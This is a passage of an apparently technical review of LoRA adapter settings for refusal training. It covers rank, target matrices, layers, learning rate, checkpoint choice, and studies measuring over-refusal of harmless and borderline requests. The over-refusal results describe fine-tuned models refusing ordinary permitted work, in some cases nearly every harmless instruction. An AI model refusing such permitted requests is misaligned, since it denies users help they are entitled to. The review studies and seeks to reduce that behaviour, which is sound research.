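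An adapter needs only one small change that makes the model refuse harmful requests without changing its other answers. Such a change may exist even if no part of the model is reserved for safety, and even if safety and general skills share many directions. Ponkshe and colleagues' results rule out only a simple way of finding it, which is to take the strongest directions of an earlier safety update and assume that they affect nothing else.

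## Which rank, layers and training length work for refusal?

Published runs have successfully trained refusal with ranks from 1 to 32, and the two studies that varied the rank reached different conclusions about which is best. In one of them, a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix per layer did about as well as any larger adapter. The learning rate and the stopping point probably matter at least as much as the rank, but researchers have rarely tuned them for refusal.

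### Reading a frontier of checkpoints

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared adapter designs on their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each design produced ten checkpoints that balanced safety and reasoning differently, and they compared the designs by their Pareto frontiers. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint of that design scores at least as well on both safety and reasoning and better on at least one.

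| Checkpoint | Safe responses | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 2 | 80% | 66% |
| Epoch 4 | 92% | 65% |
| Epoch 6 | 91% | 62% |
| Epoch 10 | 97% | 60% |

Epoch 6 is off the frontier because epoch 4 is both safer and better at reasoning. The other three are on it, and the choice between them depends on how much reasoning ability the developer would give up for safety. One design is better than another if it gives better reasoning at every level of safety.

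This method is fair to designs that learn slowly, since they can compete with a later epoch. But it picks the best of ten noisy scores, and AIME has only 30 problems, so one lucky checkpoint can improve a frontier, and a small gap between frontiers is weak evidence that one design is better. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also did not measure over-refusal, so refusing harmless requests lowers a checkpoint's score only if it refuses the exam questions too.

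### Rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that, with adapters on the MLP layers, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning accuracy on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. They take this as evidence that refusal needs only a low-rank change.

Mou and colleagues found a different pattern in chat models, where rank had a slight effect. The models lost more general ability at very small ranks and gained less safety at very large ones. On Qwen2.5-14B, they got the best result at rank 16 instead of their usual 8, and concluded that larger models need higher ranks.

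The training data is a likely reason for the disagreement. Mou and colleagues' adapters had to recognise jailbreaks and imitate GPT-4's varied responses, which may require a higher rank than refusing the plain requests in DirectRefusal. The studies also differed in their learning rates and in the capabilities to be preserved (reasoning in one, mostly general chat and knowledge in the other). Model size can't explain the disagreement, because both 14-billion-parameter models have the same Qwen2.5 architecture.

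An adapter seems to use all the rank it is given. When Mou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with ranks from 4 to 20, the number of directions with non-negligible strength in the update always equalled the rank. So a rank-20 adapter changes the weights in 20 directions, even if one would be enough.

A rank experiment can also mislead if the best learning rate changes with the rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts that when the multiplier α/r is the same for every rank, the best rate falls in proportion to 1/√r. Results on maths in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) fit this well. With α = 2r and the Adam optimizer, the best rate fell 14-fold, from 10⁻³ at rank 2 to 7 × 10⁻⁵ at rank 512, compared with a predicted drop of √(512/2) = 16-fold.

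If α stays fixed instead, the multiplier shrinks as the rank grows, and the theory predicts the same best learning rate for every rank, though in the experiments small ranks did best at somewhat lower rates. Both refusal studies report a fixed α of 16, so using one rate for all ranks was reasonable. Neither reports searching for the best rate at each rank, which would show whether one rate suited them all.

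### Which matrices?

The MLP in a Qwen layer has three matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down × [g(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

The up-projection, W_up, expands the layer's 5,120 activations to 13,824 numbers. The gate projection, W_gate, makes a second list of the same length, which the function g turns into weights that strengthen or suppress each number in the first. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists position by position. The down-projection, W_down, then compresses the result back to 5,120 numbers.

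Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried rank-1 adapters on different parts of the model. Adapting attention as well as the MLP made little difference. Adapting only the up-projection often did as well as adapting all three MLP matrices, and it did better on the two coding tests. Adapting only the gate or only the down-projection did worse.

They leave the reason open, but it may partly follow from the formula. A rank-1 change to the down-projection can move the MLP's output along only one line. A rank-1 change to the up-projection can move it in many directions, because the gate weights the change differently for each input. However, a change to the gate projection is equally flexible and still did worse.

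Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test adapting attention alone, but Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) did in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They adapted only the query and value matrices of two Llama 3 models and cut the share of attacks that succeeded to a few per cent. The up-projection may give a better balance of safety and reasoning, but a model can also learn to refuse through adapters on other matrices.

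### Which layers?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also put rank-1 adapters on the up-projections of 16 of the model's 48 layers at a time: layers 5–20 (early), 17–32 (middle) or 25–40 (late). The middle set gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. Its adapters matched adapters on all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA and were slightly behind on coding, while the early and late sets did noticeably worse. The middle set has 16 × (5,120 + 13,824) = 303,104 trainable weights, about 0.002% of the model.

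The three sets overlap, and none includes the first four layers or the last eight. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They followed each harmful request with the opening of either a refusal or a compliant answer, then estimated how much each MLP output contributed to the difference in the model's next-word predictions. The most influential outputs were mostly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with few in the middle.

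Their method may favour the early and final layers. The paired prompts end in different words, which the early layers process first, and the final layer most directly influences the next word. Xue and Mirzasoleiman provide more direct evidence about where to put an adapter, because they trained adapters and measured behaviour, though on only one model.

Kasliwal and colleagues checked their ranking by training the least influential outputs instead of the most influential. On Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered refusal of harmful requests by an average of 20 points across five categories. It also lowered refusal of harmless requests in four of the five, so the edit may have been weaker overall. On Gemma-3-4B, the average gap was less than 4 points. The best location may therefore depend on the model, and a developer who can't test several locations should probably adapt every layer. Rank-1 adapters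 on all the MLP matrices of the 14-billion-parameter model have only about 2.7 million weights.

### Settings in published runs

| Study | Rank | α | Learning rate | Epochs | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | 1 | 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | up to 10 | 1,000 in the original DirectRefusal |
| Mou and colleagues | 8 (16 for the 14B model) | 16 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 (stated only for full finetuning) | 4,050 |
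| Gupta and colleagues | 16 | 32 | 10⁻⁴ | half of one | about 1,200, or 2,400 with permitted requests |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | 32 | 16 | 10⁻⁵ | up to 12 | about 32,000 to 62,000 |

These runs differ even more in the amount of training than in rank. Gupta and colleagues' refusal-only run on Llama 3 8B took about 120 steps of 10 examples each. After four epochs, López-Ávila and colleagues' strongest configuration had taken about 20,000 steps of 8 examples each.

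Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a crude limit on how far a weight can move. The limit is 10⁻⁴ × 120 = 0.012 for Gupta and colleagues and 10⁻⁵ × 20,000 = 0.2 for López-Ávila and colleagues. The second limit is about 17 times as high, despite the lower learning rate.

The learning rate and the stopping point can matter as much as the rank, because the rank limits how many directions an adapter can use, while the learning rate and the number of steps limit how strong each direction becomes. A rank-32 adapter will hardly change the model if its update is still close to zero. But even a rank-1 adapter can do damage when trained for too long, because by Xie and Alanwar's formula a single direction becomes an intruder once it is strong enough.

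A learning rate tuned for full finetuning is usually about ten times too low for LoRA, so it can make a comparison of ranks misleading. Mou and colleagues report that their adapters learned slowly when the rate was too low. An experimenter who compared ranks 1 and 32 at such a rate might find that the model did not learn to refuse with either adapter, and wrongly blame LoRA.

### When to stop

Stopping a run at a different epoch can change the result considerably. López-Ávila and colleagues tested checkpoints throughout their runs on Qwen3-8B. In 12 runs that combined refusals with a general set of answered requests, the share of unsafe responses differed by an average of 11 percentage points between each run's best and worst epochs. In five runs on refusals alone, it differed by only about half a point. Later checkpoints often refused fewer permitted requests but gave more unsafe responses.

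The stopping point can also determine which examples the model sees. Gupta and colleagues sorted the harmful requests for their main runs from hardest to easiest and did not shuffle them, so stopping halfway left out the easier ones. They chose that cutoff after looking at how difficult the requests were, and they acknowledge this weakness.

Copying another study's number of epochs may not reproduce its model. López-Ávila and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over 12 epochs, and at epoch 4 it was still about 84% of its peak. A four-epoch run with the same kind of schedule would end with a rate near zero and produce a different model.

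### Choosing a checkpoint

Gupta and colleagues recommend judging models by the frontier of attack success and over-refusal, but a frontier usually leaves several candidates. When they trained Llama 3 8B on the hardest refusals alone, it fulfilled 2.1% of WildJailbreak attacks and refused 83.8% of the disguised permitted requests. Adding permitted requests to the training raised the first figure to 5.1% and lowered the second to 49.0%. Neither model is better on both measurements, though most developers would prefer the second.

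Developers can solve this by setting limits in advance, as Kasliwal and colleagues did when choosing how strongly to apply their edits. They looked for the strength that gave the highest refusal rate on harmful requests while keeping the rate on harmless ones below 10%, or below 15% for health and legal topics. Developers can use the same kind of rule for adapters and add a limit on lost capability.

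The developer first sets aside two datasets, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for the final test. Each should contain plain and disguised harmful requests, borderline but permitted requests, and problems that test the skills the product depends on. All rewordings of a request should go into the same dataset, and none should be in the training set.

Next, the developer trains adapters at two or three ranks, with several learning rates for each, and saves checkpoints often. The developer then takes all three measurements of every checkpoint on the first collection. Suppose the developer allows at most 10% over-refusal and requires at least 97% capability retention, and four invented checkpoints score as follows.

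| Checkpoint | Attack success | Over-refusal | Capability retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, epoch 8 | 9% | 6% | 99% |
| Rank 8, epoch 2 | 6% | 8% | 98% |
| Rank 8, epoch 4 | 3% | 17% | 98% |
| Rank 8, higher learning rate, epoch 2 | 4% | 9% | 93% |

The third checkpoint refuses too many permitted requests and the fourth has lost too much capability. Of the other two, the rank-8 adapter from epoch 2 is safer, so the developer chooses it. If no checkpoint meets the limits, then before changing the training data, the developer can try multiplying the adapters by a number slightly above or below 1, which needs no retraining.

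With 250 permitted requests, a measured over-refusal rate of 8% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the true rate could easily be above 10%. Over-refusal also varies with the random seed. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three of their runs with a different seed, the rate on XSTest differed by up to 8 points at the same epoch. If the leading candidates have close results, the developer should therefore retrain them with at least one more seed.

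The developer then tests the chosen checkpoint once on the second collection and reports those scores. The scores from the first collection will tend to be too good, because the developer used them to pick the checkpoint. If the checkpoint fails the final test, trying the runner-up on the same data would bring back this bias, so the next attempt needs new test data.

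## Does using an adapter prevent over-refusal?

Using an adapter does not prevent over-refusal. When the training data contains only harmful requests and refusals, a model with an adapter can refuse most borderline permitted requests, and sometimes almost every harmless one. Adding permitted requests to the training data greatly reduces over-refusal but has not eliminated it. Full finetuning may cause even more over-refusal, but there is little direct evidence for this.

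### Training on a model's own failures

Gupta and colleagues built their refusal data from the mistakes of the model they wanted to train. They took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 responses to each from Llama 3 8B. Three classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful, which gave every request x a difficulty score:

harmful rate(x) = number of harmful responses / 64

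A request that drew 16 harmful responses scores 0.25. They dropped the 2,607 requests that never drew a harmful response, because the model had no failure to learn from. They also dropped the five that drew only harmful responses, because there was no safe response to copy. For each of the other 2,388, they randomly picked one of the model's own safe responses as the target. Just over half of these requests drew harmful responses less than 10% of the time.

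They also took disguised permitted requests from WildJailbreak, sampled four responses to each, and kept the requests the model answered at least once. They made five training sets from this material.

| Training set | Harmful requests | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | Ordinary questions |
| Hard | Hardest first | None |
| Random | Random order | None |
| Hard-Mixed | Hardest first | One disguised permitted request after each harmful one |
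| Random-Mixed | Random order | The same disguised permitted requests |

The adapters were compared halfway through each set, when the Hard adapter had trained on the hardest 1,194 requests and the Random adapter on a random 1,194. Each harmful request had the same target response in every set, so the difference between Hard and Random comes only from which requests the adapter had seen.

The results below are for the 8B model. The first two columns use WildJailbreak's test set, and the last uses plain harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, another labelled collection.

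| Training set | Attacks fulfilled | Disguised permitted requests refused | Plain permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the hardest harmful requests (the Hard set) made attacks much less successful, but the model then refused more than four in five disguised permitted requests and about a third of plain ones. The data caused most of this over-refusal. In a control with the same adapter settings and number of examples, training on ordinary questions raised refusal of disguised permitted requests by 10 points, compared with 61 for the Hard set, and hardly changed refusal of plain requests.

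The smaller Llama 3.2 3B over-refused even more. Training on the Hard set reduced the share of attacks it fulfilled from 20.1% to 1.1%, but raised its refusal rate on disguised permitted requests from 14.3% to 90.0%, compared with 17.6% for its control. The trained model also refused 55.1% of plain permitted requests.

### What mixing in permitted requests achieves

Adding an equal number of disguised permitted requests to the training data reversed much of the over-refusal. On the 8B model, refusal of such requests fell by 35 points when training used the hardest harmful requests and by 49 points when it used random ones, while attack success rose by 3.0 and 4.8 points, respectively. The 3B model improved less and still refused 66.2% and 52.4% of the permitted requests in the two cases.

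Choosing the hardest requests made the mixed models safer but more prone to over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a random selection, which includes easier requests, teaches the model to make finer distinctions. Another possibility is that the hardest harmful requests are the best disguised, and so the most similar to permitted ones. Nobody has tested either explanation. Gupta and colleagues also trained each version with only one random seed, although the difference in over-refusal appeared on both models and on a second set of disguised permitted requests.

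Whether any of these adapters is an improvement depends on how much worse a fulfilled attack is than a needless refusal. Given 100 disguised harmful requests and 100 disguised permitted ones, the original 8B model would handle about 166 correctly. The Random-Mixed model would handle 162, the Hard-Mixed model 146 and the Hard model 114. Random-Mixed prevents 3.6 attacks at the cost of 7.6 extra refusals, so it is worth using if a fulfilled attack is more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal. Moving from Random-Mixed to Hard-Mixed prevents another 2.8 attacks but adds 19 refusals, so it is worthwhile only if an attack is about seven times as bad. (These ratios change if one kind of request is more common than the other.)

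The safety gain from mixed training was also uneven. The Random-Mixed 8B model fulfilled 4.4% of the attacks from WildGuardMix, slightly more than the original model's 3.2%. The Hard-Mixed model fulfilled 2.9%.

### Adapters that refuse almost everything

Kasliwal and colleagues trained refusal-only adapters as a baseline for their own method, and got far worse over-refusal. They used six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and trained one adapter per model for each of five categories: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. They trained each of the 30 adapters for four epochs on about 700 harmful requests from its category, paired with short stock refusals. The adapters had rank 32 and covered every linear layer.

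In tests on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the 30 trained models refused nearly all the harmful ones. They also refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of the harmless ones, compared with at most 1.4% before training. Only one model refused fewer than half of the harmless requests, and Llama 3.1 8B refused more than 90% of them whichever category it had trained on.

These were ordinary instructions, not borderline requests. The dataset pairs a harmless request for three adjectives that describe a day with a harmful request for three words for plotting a heist. A model trained only on the harmful versions can reduce its loss by refusing every short instruction of this form, and no training example penalizes this.

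The amount of training probably contributed too. Gupta and colleagues trained their Hard adapter for about 120 steps and changed only the query and value matrices. Kasliwal and colleagues used the same learning rate but trained for about 350 steps on the Llama models and about 700 on Gemma, with adapters on many more matrices.

### An alternative that subtracts one update from another

Kasliwal and colleagues propose editing a small part of the model instead. They select the top 15% or 20% of MLP outputs in their ranking of influence on refusal, which correspond to less than 5% of the model's weights. They then train two copies of the model on the same harmful requests, changing only those weights. One copy learns to refuse (θ⁺) and the other to comply (θ⁻). The edited model is

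θ′ = θ₀ + k × (θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original model and k sets the strength of the edit. There is nothing extra to run when the model is in use.

They also tried the same subtraction with ordinary adapters on every linear layer. The table compares three methods on Gemma-3-4B. Each cell gives the refusal rate on harmless requests, then on harmful ones.

| Category | Refusal-only adapter | Difference of two adapters, k = 1 | Edit restricted to selected weights |
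|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 57.0% / 99.8% | 2.2% / 83.6% | 2.8% / 90.8% |
| Hate speech | 18.6% / 99.6% | 1.0% / 86.4% | 1.2% / 91.0% |
| Health advice | 83.4% / 99.4% | 4.2% / 47.2% | 9.6% / 52.2% |
| Legal opinions | 90.8% / 99.2% | 3.2% / 23.8% | 11.2% / 36.8% |
| Sexual content | 68.6% / 99.6% | 3.6% / 83.0% | 3.2% / 74.2% |

The restricted edit keeps models from refusing everything. Across all 30 cases, the edited models refused between 0.6% and 15.8% of harmless requests. The paper's text gives the upper end as 12.8%, but its results show 15.8% for Gemma-2-9B on legal opinions. The edit works poorly on health and legal requests, where Gemma-3-4B still answered about half or more of the requests it should have refused.

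But the middle column suggests that most of the difference comes from subtracting one adapter from another, rather than from restricting the weights. Subtracting ordinary adapters kept refusals of harmless requests below 5% in every category, and on sexual content it also refused more harmful requests than the restricted edit. The reason is not obvious, since one might expect subtracting a push towards compliance to increase refusals. Effects that the two adapters share, such as a habit of giving short stock replies, may cancel out and leave a smaller change.

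Over-refusal depends heavily on strength. When Kasliwal and colleagues raised the strength k from 1 to 1.5, refusal of harmless requests in the health category rose from 4.2% to 40.2%, and at k = 2 it reached 89.2%. They tested the refusal-only adapters at full strength only, reasoning that this method has no strength setting. But a developer can multiply any LoRA update by a number below 1, so weaker versions of the same adapters might have over-refused much less.

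### Why capability scores can miss over-refusal

These results seem to conflict with those of Mou and colleagues, who also trained adapters on refusals alone but kept nearly all of their models' general abilities. The conflict arises partly because MATH-500 and HumanEval have no questions that resemble a jailbreak or mention killing a process, so a model could refuse every borderline request and still get full marks.

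Capability scores can still rule out extreme over-refusal. Mou and colleagues' adapter lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score from 71.2% to 70.2%. If the model with the adapter had refused a random third of the problems, roughly how often Gupta and colleagues' Hard model refused plain requests, its score would have fallen to about 48%. So this adapter did not make the model refuse maths problems that often.

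Mou and colleagues also trained with a learning rate a tenth of that used in the other two studies. Their harmful requests were long jailbreak prompts, which look very different from a maths problem. The style of the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues also used disguised requests and still got a large rise in refusals of plain requests.

Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Kasliwal and colleagues report capability scores for their refusal-only adapters alongside the over-refusal results described here. A model could have both a low safety tax and a high over-refusal rate, but these studies do not show how often that happens.

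### How refusal spreads to similar requests

A training step on one request also changes the model's response to others. Suppose the model trains on a harmful request x with a refusal y. For a small step with learning rate η, the effect on another request x′ is roughly

change in log p(y | x′) ≈ η × g(x′) · g(x)

where g(x) lists how strongly each trainable weight affects the log-probability of refusing x. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

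In an invented example, a model has two weights and η = 0.1. The gradient g is (2, 1) for a harmful request, (2, 0) for a borderline permitted one and (0, 1) for a request for a recipe. A training step on the harmful request alone makes the model more likely to refuse all three. It raises the log-probability of refusal by 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5 for the harmful request, 0.4 for the borderline request and 0.1 for the recipe request.

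Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal with a fuller version of this formula that covers every possible first word of the response, because the first word largely determines whether the model refuses. They trained rank-8 adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, using 1,000 harmful requests with refusals and 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers. During training, they measured the similarity between 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary requests.

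Harmful and borderline requests remained very similar by this measure throughout training, so the adapter was learning to refuse without learning to tell the two apart. The measure shows only how strongly training on one request affects refusal of the other, not whether it makes refusal more or less likely, but the refusal rates for both did rise together. By the end, the three models refused more than 20% of borderline requests, even though they had trained on 20 ordinary instructions for every refusal.

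On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing a harmless question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. The model still answered, but a small change in wording might have made it refuse.

The formula applies to both LoRA and full finetuning, except that with LoRA, g covers the adapter's weights instead of all the model's weights. Having fewer entries in g does not by itself make harmful and borderline requests less similar, so there is no general reason to expect low rank to stop refusal from spreading between them.

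### Separating the two kinds of request first

Lu and colleagues add a stage before ordinary refusal training with an adapter. They train the model on 250 borderline but permitted requests from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, so that it produces similar activations for requests of the same kind and different activations for permitted and harmful requests. The loss gives the most weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate. They apply it to a middle layer (layer 13 in the Qwen models, layer 15 in Llama) and freeze the later layers.

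They support this with a proof that, under some simplifying assumptions, the overlap between two requests' activations sets an upper limit on how strongly training on one affects the other. Lowering the limit does not guarantee a weaker effect, but the similarity between harmful and borderline requests had fallen substantially when they measured it again.

The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training and with refusal training that includes the borderline XSTest requests and answers to them. Over-refusal is measured on OR-Bench and on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Response quality is how often a judge model preferred the method's response over the ordinary refusal-trained model's.

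| Model and training | OR-Bench refused | PHTest refused | Safe responses to harmful requests | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 28% | 25% | 72% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, with borderline requests | 31% | 25% | 77% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, separation first | 17% | 14% | 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 66% | 20% | 95% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with borderline requests | 47% | 17% | 95% | 49.9% |
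| Qwen2.5-7B, separation first | 29% | 9% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 41% | 15% | 93% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, with borderline requests | 41% | 15% | 91% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, separation first | 15% | 10% | 91% | 46.0% |

Over-refusal fell on all three models, while safety improved on Qwen2.5-1.5B and barely changed on the other two. But response quality fell on the two larger models, and Llama also lost 5 or 6 points on two question-answering tests. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the true rates may be higher.

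This is good evidence that the similarity between harmful and borderline requests contributes to over-refusal. It does not show how adapters compare with full finetuning, because every refusal-training run used LoRA.

### Comparing adapters with full finetuning

The evidence that full finetuning over-refuses more than LoRA is mostly indirect. Mou et al. and Xue and Mirzasoleiman both saw their fully finetuned models refuse harmless requests. Their LoRA models had better capability scores, which suggests that the LoRA models refused fewer ordinary questions. But these results do not show which method handles borderline requests better.

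The prompt-classification experiment in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of LoRA and full finetuning, and it also measured false alarms. It used an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right like a chat model, each with about 400 million parameters. Both training methods used the same data. The table gives the share of 15,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts that each model flagged as unsafe, then the share of 655 toxic prompts it flagged.

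| Model and output | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label | 37.9% / 89.0% | 27.1% / 92.7% |
| Decoder, label | 61.7% / 78.4% | 53.3% / 72.4% |
| Decoder, written verdict | 66.0% / 81.8% | 45.7% / 73.9% |
| Decoder, written verdict and reason | 29.1% / 88.4% | 34.2% / 93.0% |

LoRA flagged more harmless prompts in three of the four comparisons. In two of those, both with the decoder, it also flagged more toxic prompts, so it may simply have been more likely to flag any prompt. In the third, with the encoder, it flagged fewer toxic prompts.

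These differences are less certain than they look because the share of harmless prompts flagged varied a lot between random seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 13 to 18 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points and 15 seeds per method, a gap of about 11 points could easily be chance. Only the 20-point gap for the written verdict is clearly larger than the noise. These results also come from the first, untuned learning rates, which were four times too high for both methods on the encoder and put LoRA at a disadvantage there.

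The content of the training responses affected false alarms more than the training method did. Adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict cut LoRA's false-alarm rate from 66.0% to 29.1%.

Flagging a prompt is also a different task from refusing it. A classifier chooses between two labels, while a chat model writes a response and can give a partial or cautious answer to a borderline request. A chat model also starts with a strong tendency to answer, which these classifiers did not have. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that LoRA protects against over-refusal, but it can't show that a chat model with an adapter would refuse more than a fully finetuned one.

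## Which permitted requests should the training set contain?

The most useful permitted requests closely resemble the forbidden ones but have a harmless purpose. In one experiment, 248 such requests reduced over-refusal far more than about 22,000 ordinary instructions did. These near-matches do not correct every mistaken refusal, so a training set also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous. Adding permitted requests usually makes the model somewhat easier to attack.

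### How many ordinary requests?

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of the balance between refusals and ordinary requests. The researchers took 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers, and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses, mostly refusals. They trained rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices of LLaMA 7B, which had no earlier chat training.

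Without the safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them, or 2% to 5% of the training set, made its responses much less harmful and hardly changed its scores on general tests. With 2,000 safety examples, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 safe questions from an early version of XSTest, such as one about where to shoot a photo. The training set still had ten ordinary instructions for every safety example, but Bianchi and colleagues suspected that too few of them resembled XSTest's safe questions.

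The grammatical form of the harmful requests also mattered. Some models were trained on questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests reworded as instructions to write a guide. The models trained only on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often. A model may therefore learn to refuse partly based on sentence form, which is a reason to use the same forms for forbidden and permitted requests.

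Mou and colleagues fully finetuned models on about 4,000 refusals combined with 4,000, 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 or 20,000 ordinary examples from OpenOrca, a large collection of general tasks with answers. More ordinary examples preserved more capability but left the models easier to attack, and no ratio avoided this trade-off. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding 12,000 ordinary examples to the refusals raised the MATH-500 score from 32.6% to 42.0%, but also raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 0.05% to 15.30%.

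This probably exaggerates the loss of safety, because the model trained only on refusals may have stopped some attacks just by over-refusing. On SG-Bench, the second jailbreak test, the mixture still lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama from 10.82% to 3.17%.

Mou and colleagues also compared sources of ordinary examples. LIMA, a small set chosen for quality, gave the largest safety gain and the largest loss of capability, and OpenOrca gave the smallest loss. But they used 10,000 examples from OpenOrca and only the 1,030 that LIMA contains. Refusals therefore made up about 29% of the OpenOrca mixture and 80% of the LIMA mixture, so the difference in results may have little to do with the quality of the examples.

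Ordinary instructions can also weaken a chat model's existing refusal behaviour. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on LoRA runs with seven chat models and no refusal training. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs that used it, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points. Data for a single task mostly changed compliance by only a few points, although the arithmetic problems in GSM-8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Adding thousands of ordinary instructions to a chat model's refusal training therefore probably weakens its refusals to some extent. Bianchi and colleagues did not face this problem, because their base model had little refusal behaviour to begin with.

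### Matching permitted requests to forbidden ones

Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal to what they call refusal triggers, the harmless parts of harmful training requests. One of their examples is a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The theft is the reason to refuse, but the model may also learn to associate refusing with filing cabinets, office documents, and requests to explain steps.

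To test this, they used the harmless rewrites mentioned earlier, which GPT-4o made by removing only the harmful part of each training request. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then produced three further versions, each less similar to the original. The least similar version of the filing-cabinet request asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 8B without its original refusals declined these harmless requests. As before, α is the weight on refusals in the loss.

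| Harmless version | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same details, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Rewording alone barely changed the refusal rate. The rate fell as the requests shared fewer details with the harmful ones, but at α = 0.2 the model still refused even the least similar versions nearly half the time.

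The proposed remedy is to train on these harmless rewrites, paired with answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such rewrites with about 22,000 Alpaca instructions, using the same harmful data in both cases. Koala contains ordinary chat requests, and SorryBench contains harmful ones.

| Model and permitted data | Koala refused | Hard OR-Bench refused | GSM-8K refused | SorryBench fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
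| Llama 3 8B, before training | 5.0% | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 57.2% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, matched requests | 21.1% | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 3.3% | 10.4% | 0% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 43.3% | 99.6% | 30.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, matched requests | 15.0% | 51.6% | 0% | 4.9% |

Training on the matched requests reduced over-refusal on every test, with about one-ninetieth as many examples. It also let more harmful requests through, 8.0% against 1.4% on Llama. The gap was wider in a version of the experiment that used reinforcement learning, at 25.3% against 8.2%. According to the paper's text, the matched requests brought refusals below the untrained model's level, but in the results above refusals are at or above that level on every test.

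Similarity seems to explain the benefit. When the training set used the versions with one detail dropped, Llama refused 54.6% of Koala requests instead of 21.1%, almost as many as after training on Alpaca. SorryBench compliance fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. Such a large effect of one detail on ordinary chat requests is surprising and needs replication.

The Alpaca result is also surprisingly bad. Xue and colleagues' model refused nearly all OR-Bench prompts, while Lu and colleagues' adapter for Llama 3 8B, also trained on refusals and Alpaca, refused 41%. Xue and colleagues may have weighted refusals more heavily, but they do not report α for this comparison. They also do not say whether they used LoRA or full finetuning, so their numbers are not direct evidence about adapters.

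Adding borderline XSTest questions to the training data helped only one of the three models that Lu and colleagues trained with adapters. Those questions made up only about 1% of the training set and weren't written to match its harmful requests. Xue and colleagues' rewrites were the only permitted examples in their training set, and each came from one of its harmful requests. Either difference could explain why the rewrites worked better. Gupta and colleagues did use adapters, and over-refusal fell substantially when they mixed harmful and disguised permitted requests one to one.

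### Different requests correct different mistakes

López-Ávila and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on adapters. They trained Qwen3-8B with rank-32 adapters to refuse requests for political manipulation. They used a language model to generate the harmful requests from a list of political subtopics and 38 invented personas, with controls on length.

López-Ávila and colleagues first made sure that the refusals covered the difficult requests. They instructed Qwen3-8B to decline each request and used WildGuard to check that it had. A single attempt failed on 8,009 of 40,293 requests (19.88%). Dropping those requests could remove the cases in which the model most needs training. Retrying with firmer instructions left only 79 failures (0.20%). Another remedy was to reuse a general refusal that the model had written for a different request. The researchers do not claim that any of these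 methods produced the best final model, so the benefit of fuller coverage is still unclear.

Harmful requests used the ordinary SFT loss. For permitted requests, the loss penalised changes from the original model's predictions. At each position in the answer, the penalty is

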